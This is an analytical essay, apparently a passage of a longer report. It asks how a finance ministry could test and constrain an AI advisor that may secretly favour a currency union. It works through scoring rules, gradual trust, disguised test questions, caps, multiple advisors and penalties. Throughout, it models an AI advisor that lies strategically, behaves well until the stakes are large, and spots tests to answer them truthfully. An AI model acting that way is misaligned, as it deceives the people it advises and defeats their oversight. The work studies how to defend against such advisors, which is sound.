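Yiling Chen and colleagues found that the ways of deciding that keep the advisor truthful are those that give every option some chance of being chosen, as summarised in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026). For example, the minister could commit to taking the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. She would then divide the system's score by the probability she had given the option she took. A score on the unlikely option would be multiplied by 20, which exactly makes up for how rarely she takes it.

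The expected total is now the sum of the two forecasts' expected scores, whichever option looks better. Truthful reporting gives 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. The lie about joining raises the total to about 0.63, so lying no longer improves the score.

No sensible minister would accept a 5% chance of abandoning the currency against her own judgement. A 0.1% chance would be less risky, but the advisor's score would then depend on a thousandfold penalty that almost never applies. The advisor would also have to believe that she would go through with it.

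Randomising is much more reasonable for small decisions. The ministry could ask the system how a new reminder letter would affect late tax payments, send the letter to a random half of taxpayers and score the forecasts for both groups. The monthly figures don't provide this kind of record on questions about causes. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying something similar with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. According to Alexander, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Either method would show whether a system can predict the effects of actions, but not whether it would be honest about the currency, because a system whose aim concerns the currency has no reason to lie about reminder letters or a game.

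So far, the advisor in this example has cared only about accuracy. An advisor that wants a particular decision has another reason to lie, and an accuracy score may not be enough to stop it. Craig Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), considers paying such an expert to offset its interest in the decision, and derives a bound on how much the decision maker can lose if she knows that interest only roughly. He also considers making the choice partly random, with an option's chances rising gradually as its forecast gets more favorable, so that a small exaggeration has only a small effect. The minister doesn't know what her system wants, or whether she could offer it anything that would count as payment.

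Lovén and Tarkoma study a decision maker who uses one report both to score an advisor and to decide whether to approve its plan. They prove that when perfect selection is possible, the approval rule that serves her best always gives some advisors a reason to misreport. But the distortion is predictable, so she can allow for it.

Suppose she wants to approve plans with at least a 60% chance of success. Under the Brier score, an advisor that believes the probability is p but reports r worsens its expected score by (p − r)². If approval is worth 0.04 to it on the same scale, it will exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points to get approval, because 0.2² is 0.04. She should therefore set the bar at 80%. An advisor that believes 60% will be just willing to report 80%, but one that believes 55% will not. She then approves exactly the right plans, although many of the 80% forecasts are exaggerated.

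This works only if approval is not worth too much. Nobody can report more than 100%, so an advisor whose true estimate is 60% can lose at most 0.4², or 0.16, by exaggerating. If approval is worth more than that, even some advisors with worse plans will claim certainty, and no bar will perfectly separate the better plans from the worse ones. For a system with a strong preference for the currency union, approval would probably outweigh a slightly worse accuracy score.

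The formula also penalizes the advisor for inaccuracy whether or not she approves the plan. But if she rejects the union, nobody will find out whether the forecast of its success was right. So a ministry could use this method for plans whose results it will see either way, but not for the currency decision.

### Past decisions withheld from the AI

Many large decisions in history have known long-run results. The ministry could give an AI the documents available at the time of an old currency union, ask for a recommendation and ten-year forecasts, and score them the same afternoon, if the AI had no information about what followed. This is the only quick way to build a record of forecasts over the period that matters to the minister.

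The hard part is keeping the results from the AI. A model trained on accounts of what happened later may use them without this showing in its answer, and famous decisions affect textbooks, memoirs and even how people write about the years before them. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes as error-prone the method used in studies that claimed AI had beaten top human forecasters on questions that had already resolved. According to the paper, many of those studies report problems with leaked information.

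Developers could train a model only on text from before a given date, then check for leaks by asking about later events that nobody could have foreseen. But a model trained on less material may be less able than the ministry's system, and it would not necessarily have the same aims. A good result would be better evidence for the developers' way of building forecasters than for the system that advises the minister. For a closer match, they could leave a few obscure cases out of that system's own training data, which is easier to do for a little-known monetary reform than for the creation of the euro.

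Historical cases don't show what would have happened under the option not taken. If a country joined a union and then grew slowly, it might have done worse outside. The outcome may also have depended heavily on luck. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their nuclear forecasts as if Iran had openly acquired nuclear weapons, the one alternative history they found moderately plausible. The specialists kept their advantage, but with only a handful of currency unions to judge, one chance event could reverse the result. The ministry should therefore score many specific forecasts within each case, such as interest rates, trade and bank failures, instead of only asking whether the recommendation turned out well.

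A historical case is a weak test of the system's motives if the system recognises it, because a false answer about a decision made 40 years ago gains it nothing. The ministry could change the names, dates and currencies so that an old case looked like a live request from another government. If the system then slanted its forecasts towards union, the ministry could detect the slant within a day by checking them against the known results, instead of waiting ten years. But the system knows a great deal of economic history and might still recognise the case.

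## Setting the stakes of the record

A disguised historical case tempts a strategic advisor only if the advisor thinks a real decision depends on its answer. The ministry could avoid the need for disguise by judging the advisor on real high-stakes decisions. It could also start with small decisions and work upwards, hide which decisions matter, limit what any one answer can change, or penalize whoever gives bad advice.

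### Matching the stakes

The finance ministry might apply stakes matching by judging the system on its advice about whether to rescue the largest bank or whether to default on the foreign debt. This approach depends on the assumption that an advisor willing to mislead the minister about the currency would sometimes mislead her about those decisions too.

Such decisions are rare, and a short record rules out very little. If the system misleads the minister on a share p of large decisions, the chance that it misleads the minister on none of n such decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 30 decisions, the bound is about 10%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 decisions, or 150 years at two a year.

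The bound also assumes that the ministry can recognise misleading advice, but the ministry usually sees only whether the advice turned out well. Suppose an honest system is right on 70% of large decisions. An equally able system that reverses its advice on a tenth of them is right about 66% of the time. The ministry would need more than 500 decisions before that gap was twice the typical effect of luck.

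If 30 governments that use the same system pooled their records, the records might cover 30 large decisions within a few months. But a system trying to get one particular country to join a currency union has no reason to mislead the other 29.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats the currency question as one more draw from the same population. If the system would lie only about the currency, its failure rate on everything else is zero, and no number of honest answers on other questions will reveal what it intends. An advisor waiting for a larger prize can pass every test that offers a smaller one. Even a bank rescue, which may matter as much to the country as the currency does, may not matter to the system at all.

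Stakes matching adds little burden if the ministry uses decisions it has to make anyway, but it is reckless if the ministry takes on large risks just to test its advisor. One compromise is to record the system's advice on large decisions while officials decide without it. A lie then does no harm, but it also gains the system nothing, so a strategic advisor that knows about the arrangement will answer truthfully. To restore the incentive to lie, the ministry has to follow the advice sometimes and keep the system from knowing when.

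### Raising the stakes gradually

A manager who doesn't know whether a new employee will shirk can start with small projects and assign larger ones as long as the work is good. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, analysed partnerships in which both sides have this uncertainty and set the stakes together. His later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first. If the initial stakes are low enough, the loss from a bad partner is smaller than the expected benefit of finding a good one.

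Two conditions govern the pace, and they serve different purposes. To keep an advisor honest, its gain from lying now must stay below the value of honest advice now plus continued trust later. Suppose the system values each year of being consulted at 1, and counts each later year at 90% of the one before. If the ministry would discover a lie and drop the system within a year, the future trust at risk is worth

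0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

The system gains 10 from honesty, including the 1 it gets this year for honest advice, so it will stay honest as long as no lie would gain it more.

If the system would gain more than it would lose by lying about the largest decisions, it will lie sooner or later. The ministry wants that lie to come while the stakes are low, which requires that the system do better by lying now than by waiting. But rising stakes make waiting more attractive.

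*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) shows how much the pace matters. In its model, a manager chooses the size of a project in each round, and the employee then cooperates or betrays her. Betrayal ends the relationship. In one set of examples, when the project is at full size, an employee gets 1 per round from cooperating, and the bad employees would get between 11.5 and 30 from a betrayal.

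The same employees can behave very differently from one equilibrium to another. In one, the stakes grow by about 0.9% a round and every bad employee betrays the manager in the first round. In another, the stakes grow by about 6.8% a round and every bad employee behaves perfectly until the project reaches full size in round 30.

These rates come from comparing betrayal in one round with betrayal in the next. An employee who would gain x at full size is indifferent when the stakes grow by a factor of

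(x − 1) / (0.905x),

where 0.905 is how much he values the next round relative to this one. For x = 30 the factor is 1.068, and for x = 11.5 it is 1.009. If the stakes grow faster than this, he waits.

At these rates, a record takes a long time to reach important decisions. If the currency union is 1,000 times as important as the first question, the ministry needs about 105 rounds at 6.8% and about 760 at 0.9%. With one round a month, that is nearly nine years or more than 63. Each round also has to resolve before the next begins, which is possible for inflation forecasts but not for most large policies.

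The employee in this model likes being trusted. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, a draft paper by Kreps (2018), considers a cheat who dislikes behaving well and does so only to get a chance to cheat on something larger. Among people who enjoy the relationship, those with the most to gain from betrayal act first, because the ordinary benefits of cooperation mean less to them. The order is reversed among people who hate it, since only a large prize makes the pretence worthwhile, and those with the most to gain wait longest. The most dangerous advisors may therefore be the first or the last to reveal themselves, and the ministry is unlikely to know in advance which to expect.

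Even the best schedule may not catch every cheat. In one of Kreps's examples, the decision maker has a 50% chance of a good partner, a 35% chance of a cheat seeking a small prize and a 15% chance of a cheat seeking a large one. A betrayal at full scale hurts her seven times as much as a round of good treatment helps her. Her best plan starts at about 30% of full scale and reaches 100% after five rounds. The cheat seeking the small prize betrays her at once, but the one seeking the large prize behaves well for five rounds and then betrays her at full scale.

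She accepts this because she benefits from his good behaviour in the meantime, and because a later loss counts for less. The plan is worth 3.1 to her, compared with 1.5 if she had started at full scale. That is reasonable when the most she can lose is seven rounds of benefits, but a country could lose far more by abolishing its currency.

Raising the stakes gradually also takes patience. Once the manager passes the point where a bad employee would have betrayed her, she concludes that her employee is good and wants to skip ahead to full stakes. A bad employee who expects this waits until then to betray her. A minister whose system has done well will face the same temptation, along with pressure from colleagues who think the caution is wasting money. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the best equilibria, but not when the partners can renegotiate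 as they go. The ministry would therefore do better to fix the schedule in advance, perhaps in law.

### An experiment with gradual trust

In practice, people do start small, and untrustworthy partners take advantage of it. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, had 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz play repeated games in pairs. In each round, one player could place no, low, medium or high trust in the other, who could honour the trust or keep more money by breaking it. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so nobody knew which would be the last. One in eight of the trusted players was a computer that always honoured trust.

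In the standard version, 67% of first moves were low trust. In the first round, human players honoured low trust 59% of the time but high trust only 24%. Pairings were random, so the players who faced low trust were probably similar to those who faced high trust. If so, at least three in five of those who honoured low trust would not have honoured high trust. Many of them later said that they had imitated the computer in the hope of getting more trust in the next round.

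Starting small can also waste good opportunities. Kartal and colleagues compared this game with one in which players could choose only high trust or none. They measured joint earnings on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation). In the standard version, players reached 0.33 when they could build trust gradually and 0.46 when they couldn't. Gradual trust raised joint earnings in only one of the four versions, from 0.01 to 0.13. In that version, trust brought smaller gains, and three of every eight trusted players were computers that always betrayed trust. Joint earnings did not differ significantly in the remaining two versions.

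A ministry that is fairly confident in its system would give up real benefits by going slowly on ordinary decisions. Going slowly makes more sense when the ministry has good reason to suspect the system, or when one betrayal could do more damage than years of good advice could repair.

### The last step

Gradual trust gives a strategic advisor no reason to be honest on its last decision, because it depends on the advisor having something to lose later. Kartal and colleagues point out that a known end causes problems well before the last round, because the relationship loses value as the stakes are supposed to grow.

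*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that stakes can still rise towards a known end in a model of repeated advice. In the model, the decision maker is the one who may have a hidden aim, and the parties can divide the total stakes among the rounds as they like. If the possible conflict is severe, they keep the stakes very small for a long time and raise them quickly near the end. The prospect of large decisions gives a biased party a reason to behave well early on, but nothing restrains it in the last round.

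The parties in this model don't want to expose a biased partner at the start, since exchanging information with one is still useful. Asking many small questions before a very large one may therefore produce years of cooperation while doing little to reveal whom to trust with the large one.

Even if the ministry kept using the system after the currency decision, slow results would weaken the threat of losing the ministry's trust. In the earlier example, the system lost trust worth 9 if the ministry discovered the lie within a year. If the ministry discovered the lie and dropped the system only after ten years, the present value of that loss would be about 3.5.

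The minister also can't scale the decision down, because a country can't abolish its currency on a small scale first. Hua and Watson find that trust is always possible in their model if the manager can start with a small enough project. If she can choose only the full project or nothing, and good employees are rare enough, she can't trust anyone.

### Hiding the stakes

The ministry could leave the stakes of each question unchanged but make them hard for the system to detect, by mixing invented questions with real ones. A strategic advisor that deliberately gave false advice on an apparently important decision would then risk being caught without having influenced a real one.

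Suppose a lie gains the system 100 when the question is real and costs it 20 when the question is a test, because it loses some of the minister's trust. If a share p of the apparently important questions is real, a lie gains it on average

100p − 20(1 − p).

This is negative only when p is less than 20/120, or one in six. So the ministry needs more than five convincing tests for every real question. If the currency union were worth 1,000 to the system, it would need more than 50. A heavier penalty for failing a test would reduce these numbers. With a penalty of 100, for example, slightly more than one test per real question would protect a decision worth 100.

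The calculation assumes that the system can't tell tests from real questions, and models increasingly can, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's misbehaviour tests.

Tests deter lying much less if the system can recognize them, even imperfectly. With ten tests for each real question, a lie would lose the system about 9 on average if it can't tell them apart. But if it spots eight of the ten and answers those truthfully, only two tests and the real question remain, and a lie on one of those three gains it 20 on average. To make lying unprofitable again, the ministry would need more than 25 tests per real question, or more than 500 if the system could spot 99% of them.

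The currency question is especially hard to imitate in a test because it takes so long to resolve. A system might infer that the question is real, since nobody would set a test they couldn't mark for ten years. The ministry can mark some tests sooner by varying which option serves the suspected aim, but the system may have learned about this method too.

Officials could also disguise a large question by splitting it into small ones. Instead of asking whether to join the union, they could ask separately how exports respond to the exchange rate, how much foreign debt the banks hold and how quickly wages adjust in a recession. Spread over several months among hundreds of routine requests, these questions might not reveal what decision they were for, and some of the answers would be easy to check. However, someone in the ministry would then have to combine the answers into a recommendation, and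 the minister consulted the system partly because nobody there could. A capable system might also work out what the questions had in common, particularly if the newspapers were already discussing the union.

Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. Staff have to write realistic tests and regularly deceive the system. An honest advisor that has seen many invented bank runs may give poor advice during a real one because it reasonably but wrongly believes the reports are false.

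### Limiting what trust can buy

The ministry can also leave the record as it is and reduce what a lie could achieve. It could cap its reliance on the system, for example by letting the system's advice move no more than a fixed sum of public money each year. If a cap reduced the gain from a lie from 100 to 20, the ministry would need only slightly more than one convincing test per real question, instead of more than five.

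A cap doesn't make a bad bet worth taking, though. Suppose the system has a five in six chance of being honest, and a country that follows its advice in full gains 10 if it is honest and loses 60 if it isn't. The average result is a loss of about 1.7. Following the advice at a tenth of the scale reduces the average loss to about 0.17, but ignoring the advice would avoid the loss entirely.

Caps help more when harm grows faster than benefit. If a tenth of the scale brought a tenth of the benefit but only a hundredth of the harm, the average result would be a gain of about 0.7. A government's losses may well follow this pattern, since it might recover from one bad investment but not from a hundred at once. The cap must apply to all copies of the system together, because if ten departments each rely on a copy up to their own limit, an aim shared by the copies could affect ten times as much as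 any one department intended.

Reversible steps limit the harm in a similar way and also provide information. Before joining the union, the country could accept the neighbour's currency for tax payments, and then fix its exchange rate for a few years. If either step went badly, the country could reverse it. But the trial may make the union look worse or better than it would be. Traders may attack a fixed exchange rate because they think the government will abandon it, which would not be a problem in a full union. A trial during a calm period also might not show how the country would cope with a crisis.

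A strategic advisor would probably give good advice on the reversible steps and save its influence for the irreversible one. It might also argue that the country should join at once because a slow approach would scare investors. An honest advisor could believe the same thing, so urgency doesn't prove bad faith, but it is still a reason for the minister to get a second opinion.

### Asking several advisors

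Independent advisors provide an immediate check, even on a one-off decision. Suppose the minister consults three systems, each with a one in six chance of being strategic and favouring the union. If these chances are independent, there is a 7% chance that at least two are strategic and a 0.5% chance that all three are. A strategic advisor also has less reason to lie if it expects honest ones to contradict it, just as the Germans had less reason to lie when Moscow compared reports from several networks.

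If the three systems share a developer or learned from much the same data, their chances of being strategic aren't independent. Suppose half of each system's one-in-six risk comes from a common source that would affect all three. The chance that at least two are strategic is then about 10%, and the chance that all three are is more than 8%. However many systems of the same kind are added, the chance that all of them are strategic can't fall below one in twelve.

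Disagreement is also difficult to interpret when the question is hard. If three honest systems are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will all agree on a yes-or-no question only 37% of the time. A split vote is therefore a reason to investigate further, but only weak evidence that any system is lying. The ministry would learn more by asking each system to find specific errors in the others' arguments.

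This works only if the systems give reasons that someone can check. A recommendation to join might depend on claims about the neighbour's banking laws, the share of exports that go there and what happened to wages in earlier unions. Officials can verify many of these claims today, even though they won't know for ten years whether the recommendation was right. The method works best in a field like mathematics, where checking every step establishes the conclusion, and less well in economic policy, where the conclusion can be wrong even if all the facts are correct.

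A strategic advisor could present only the true facts that support its preferred option. A rival advisor would have a reason to point out the omissions only if it had a different aim. Checking also takes expert time, and officials lose much of the benefit of fast AI advice if they spend months verifying each recommendation.

### Penalties and deposits

The ministry could also attach a financial penalty to bad advice, as escrow does to cheating by sellers. Kreps briefly considers a contract that would require a cheat to compensate his victim in full. If he would have to pay more than he gains by cheating, he refuses to sign, which reveals that he is a cheat. If he gains much more than his victim loses, he may sign, cheat in every round and pay her enough to keep her happy.

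An advisor is harder to punish fairly than a seller who never sent the goods, because honest advice can turn out badly. Suppose honest advice on the currency has a 70% chance of proving right and a lie has a 30% chance. If advisors are fined for being wrong, an honest advisor loses 30% of the fine on average and a liar loses 70%. To deter a lie that gains 100, the difference, 40% of the fine, must exceed 100, so the fine must exceed 250. The honest advisor would then expect to lose at least 75, and the ministry would have to pay it that much to take part.

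A delayed penalty must be larger still. If the system discounts the future by 10% a year, a penalty ten years away must exceed about 717 to have the same effect. If the ministry holds a deposit from the start, the money will at least be there. But the harm from a failed currency union could easily exceed what any developer could afford to deposit.

It is also unclear what an AI system could lose. A fine has no effect on a system that owns nothing and doesn't care about money. Fining the developer gives the company a reason to test for hidden aims and to avoid building in its own bias, which may be the most useful thing a financial penalty can do. But such a fine won't deter a system whose aim the developer neither chose nor noticed, unless the system cares what happens to the developer.

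The ministry could instead threaten something the system might value, such as its continued use. Gradual trust relies on the same incentive, so this threat has the same weakness at the last decision. The developer may also have replaced the system before the results are known. A threat to retrain or delete any version the ministry catches lying matters only if that version cares about its own future or its aims.

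Experiments could show whether a particular system responds to penalties. The model in *The Confidence Game* responded somewhat to payoffs, but researchers had told it to earn as much as possible. A better test would vary the penalty without changing the system's goals and measure whether its answers changed. If they didn't, the system might be honest, or that penalty might not matter to its goals.

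The table shows how each design holds up under four conditions, all of which could apply to the currency decision.

| Design | The decision happens only once | Results take years | The advisor can read the stakes | Several advisors share an aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes matching | Few comparable cases exist | The record grows too slowly | The advisor can wait for a larger prize | All of them can have clean records |
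| Raising stakes gradually | Fails at the last step | Each step must wait for results | The advisor waits if stakes rise too fast | All of them can wait |
| Hiding the stakes | Can work if tests are convincing | Needs tests that officials can mark sooner | Fails | Works only if none can spot the tests |
| Caps and reversible steps | Help only if the decision is divisible | Harm may build up before anyone notices | Still limit the harm | Need one limit for all advisors together |
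| Independent advisors | Can work | Can work, since comparison is immediate | Can still work | Fails |
| Reasons that officials can check | Help | Help with facts more than forecasts | The advisor may choose facts selectively | Nobody may point out the omissions |
| Penalties and deposits | Can work if the advisor cares about the loss | Need to be much larger | Must grow with the stakes | Each advisor must have something to lose |
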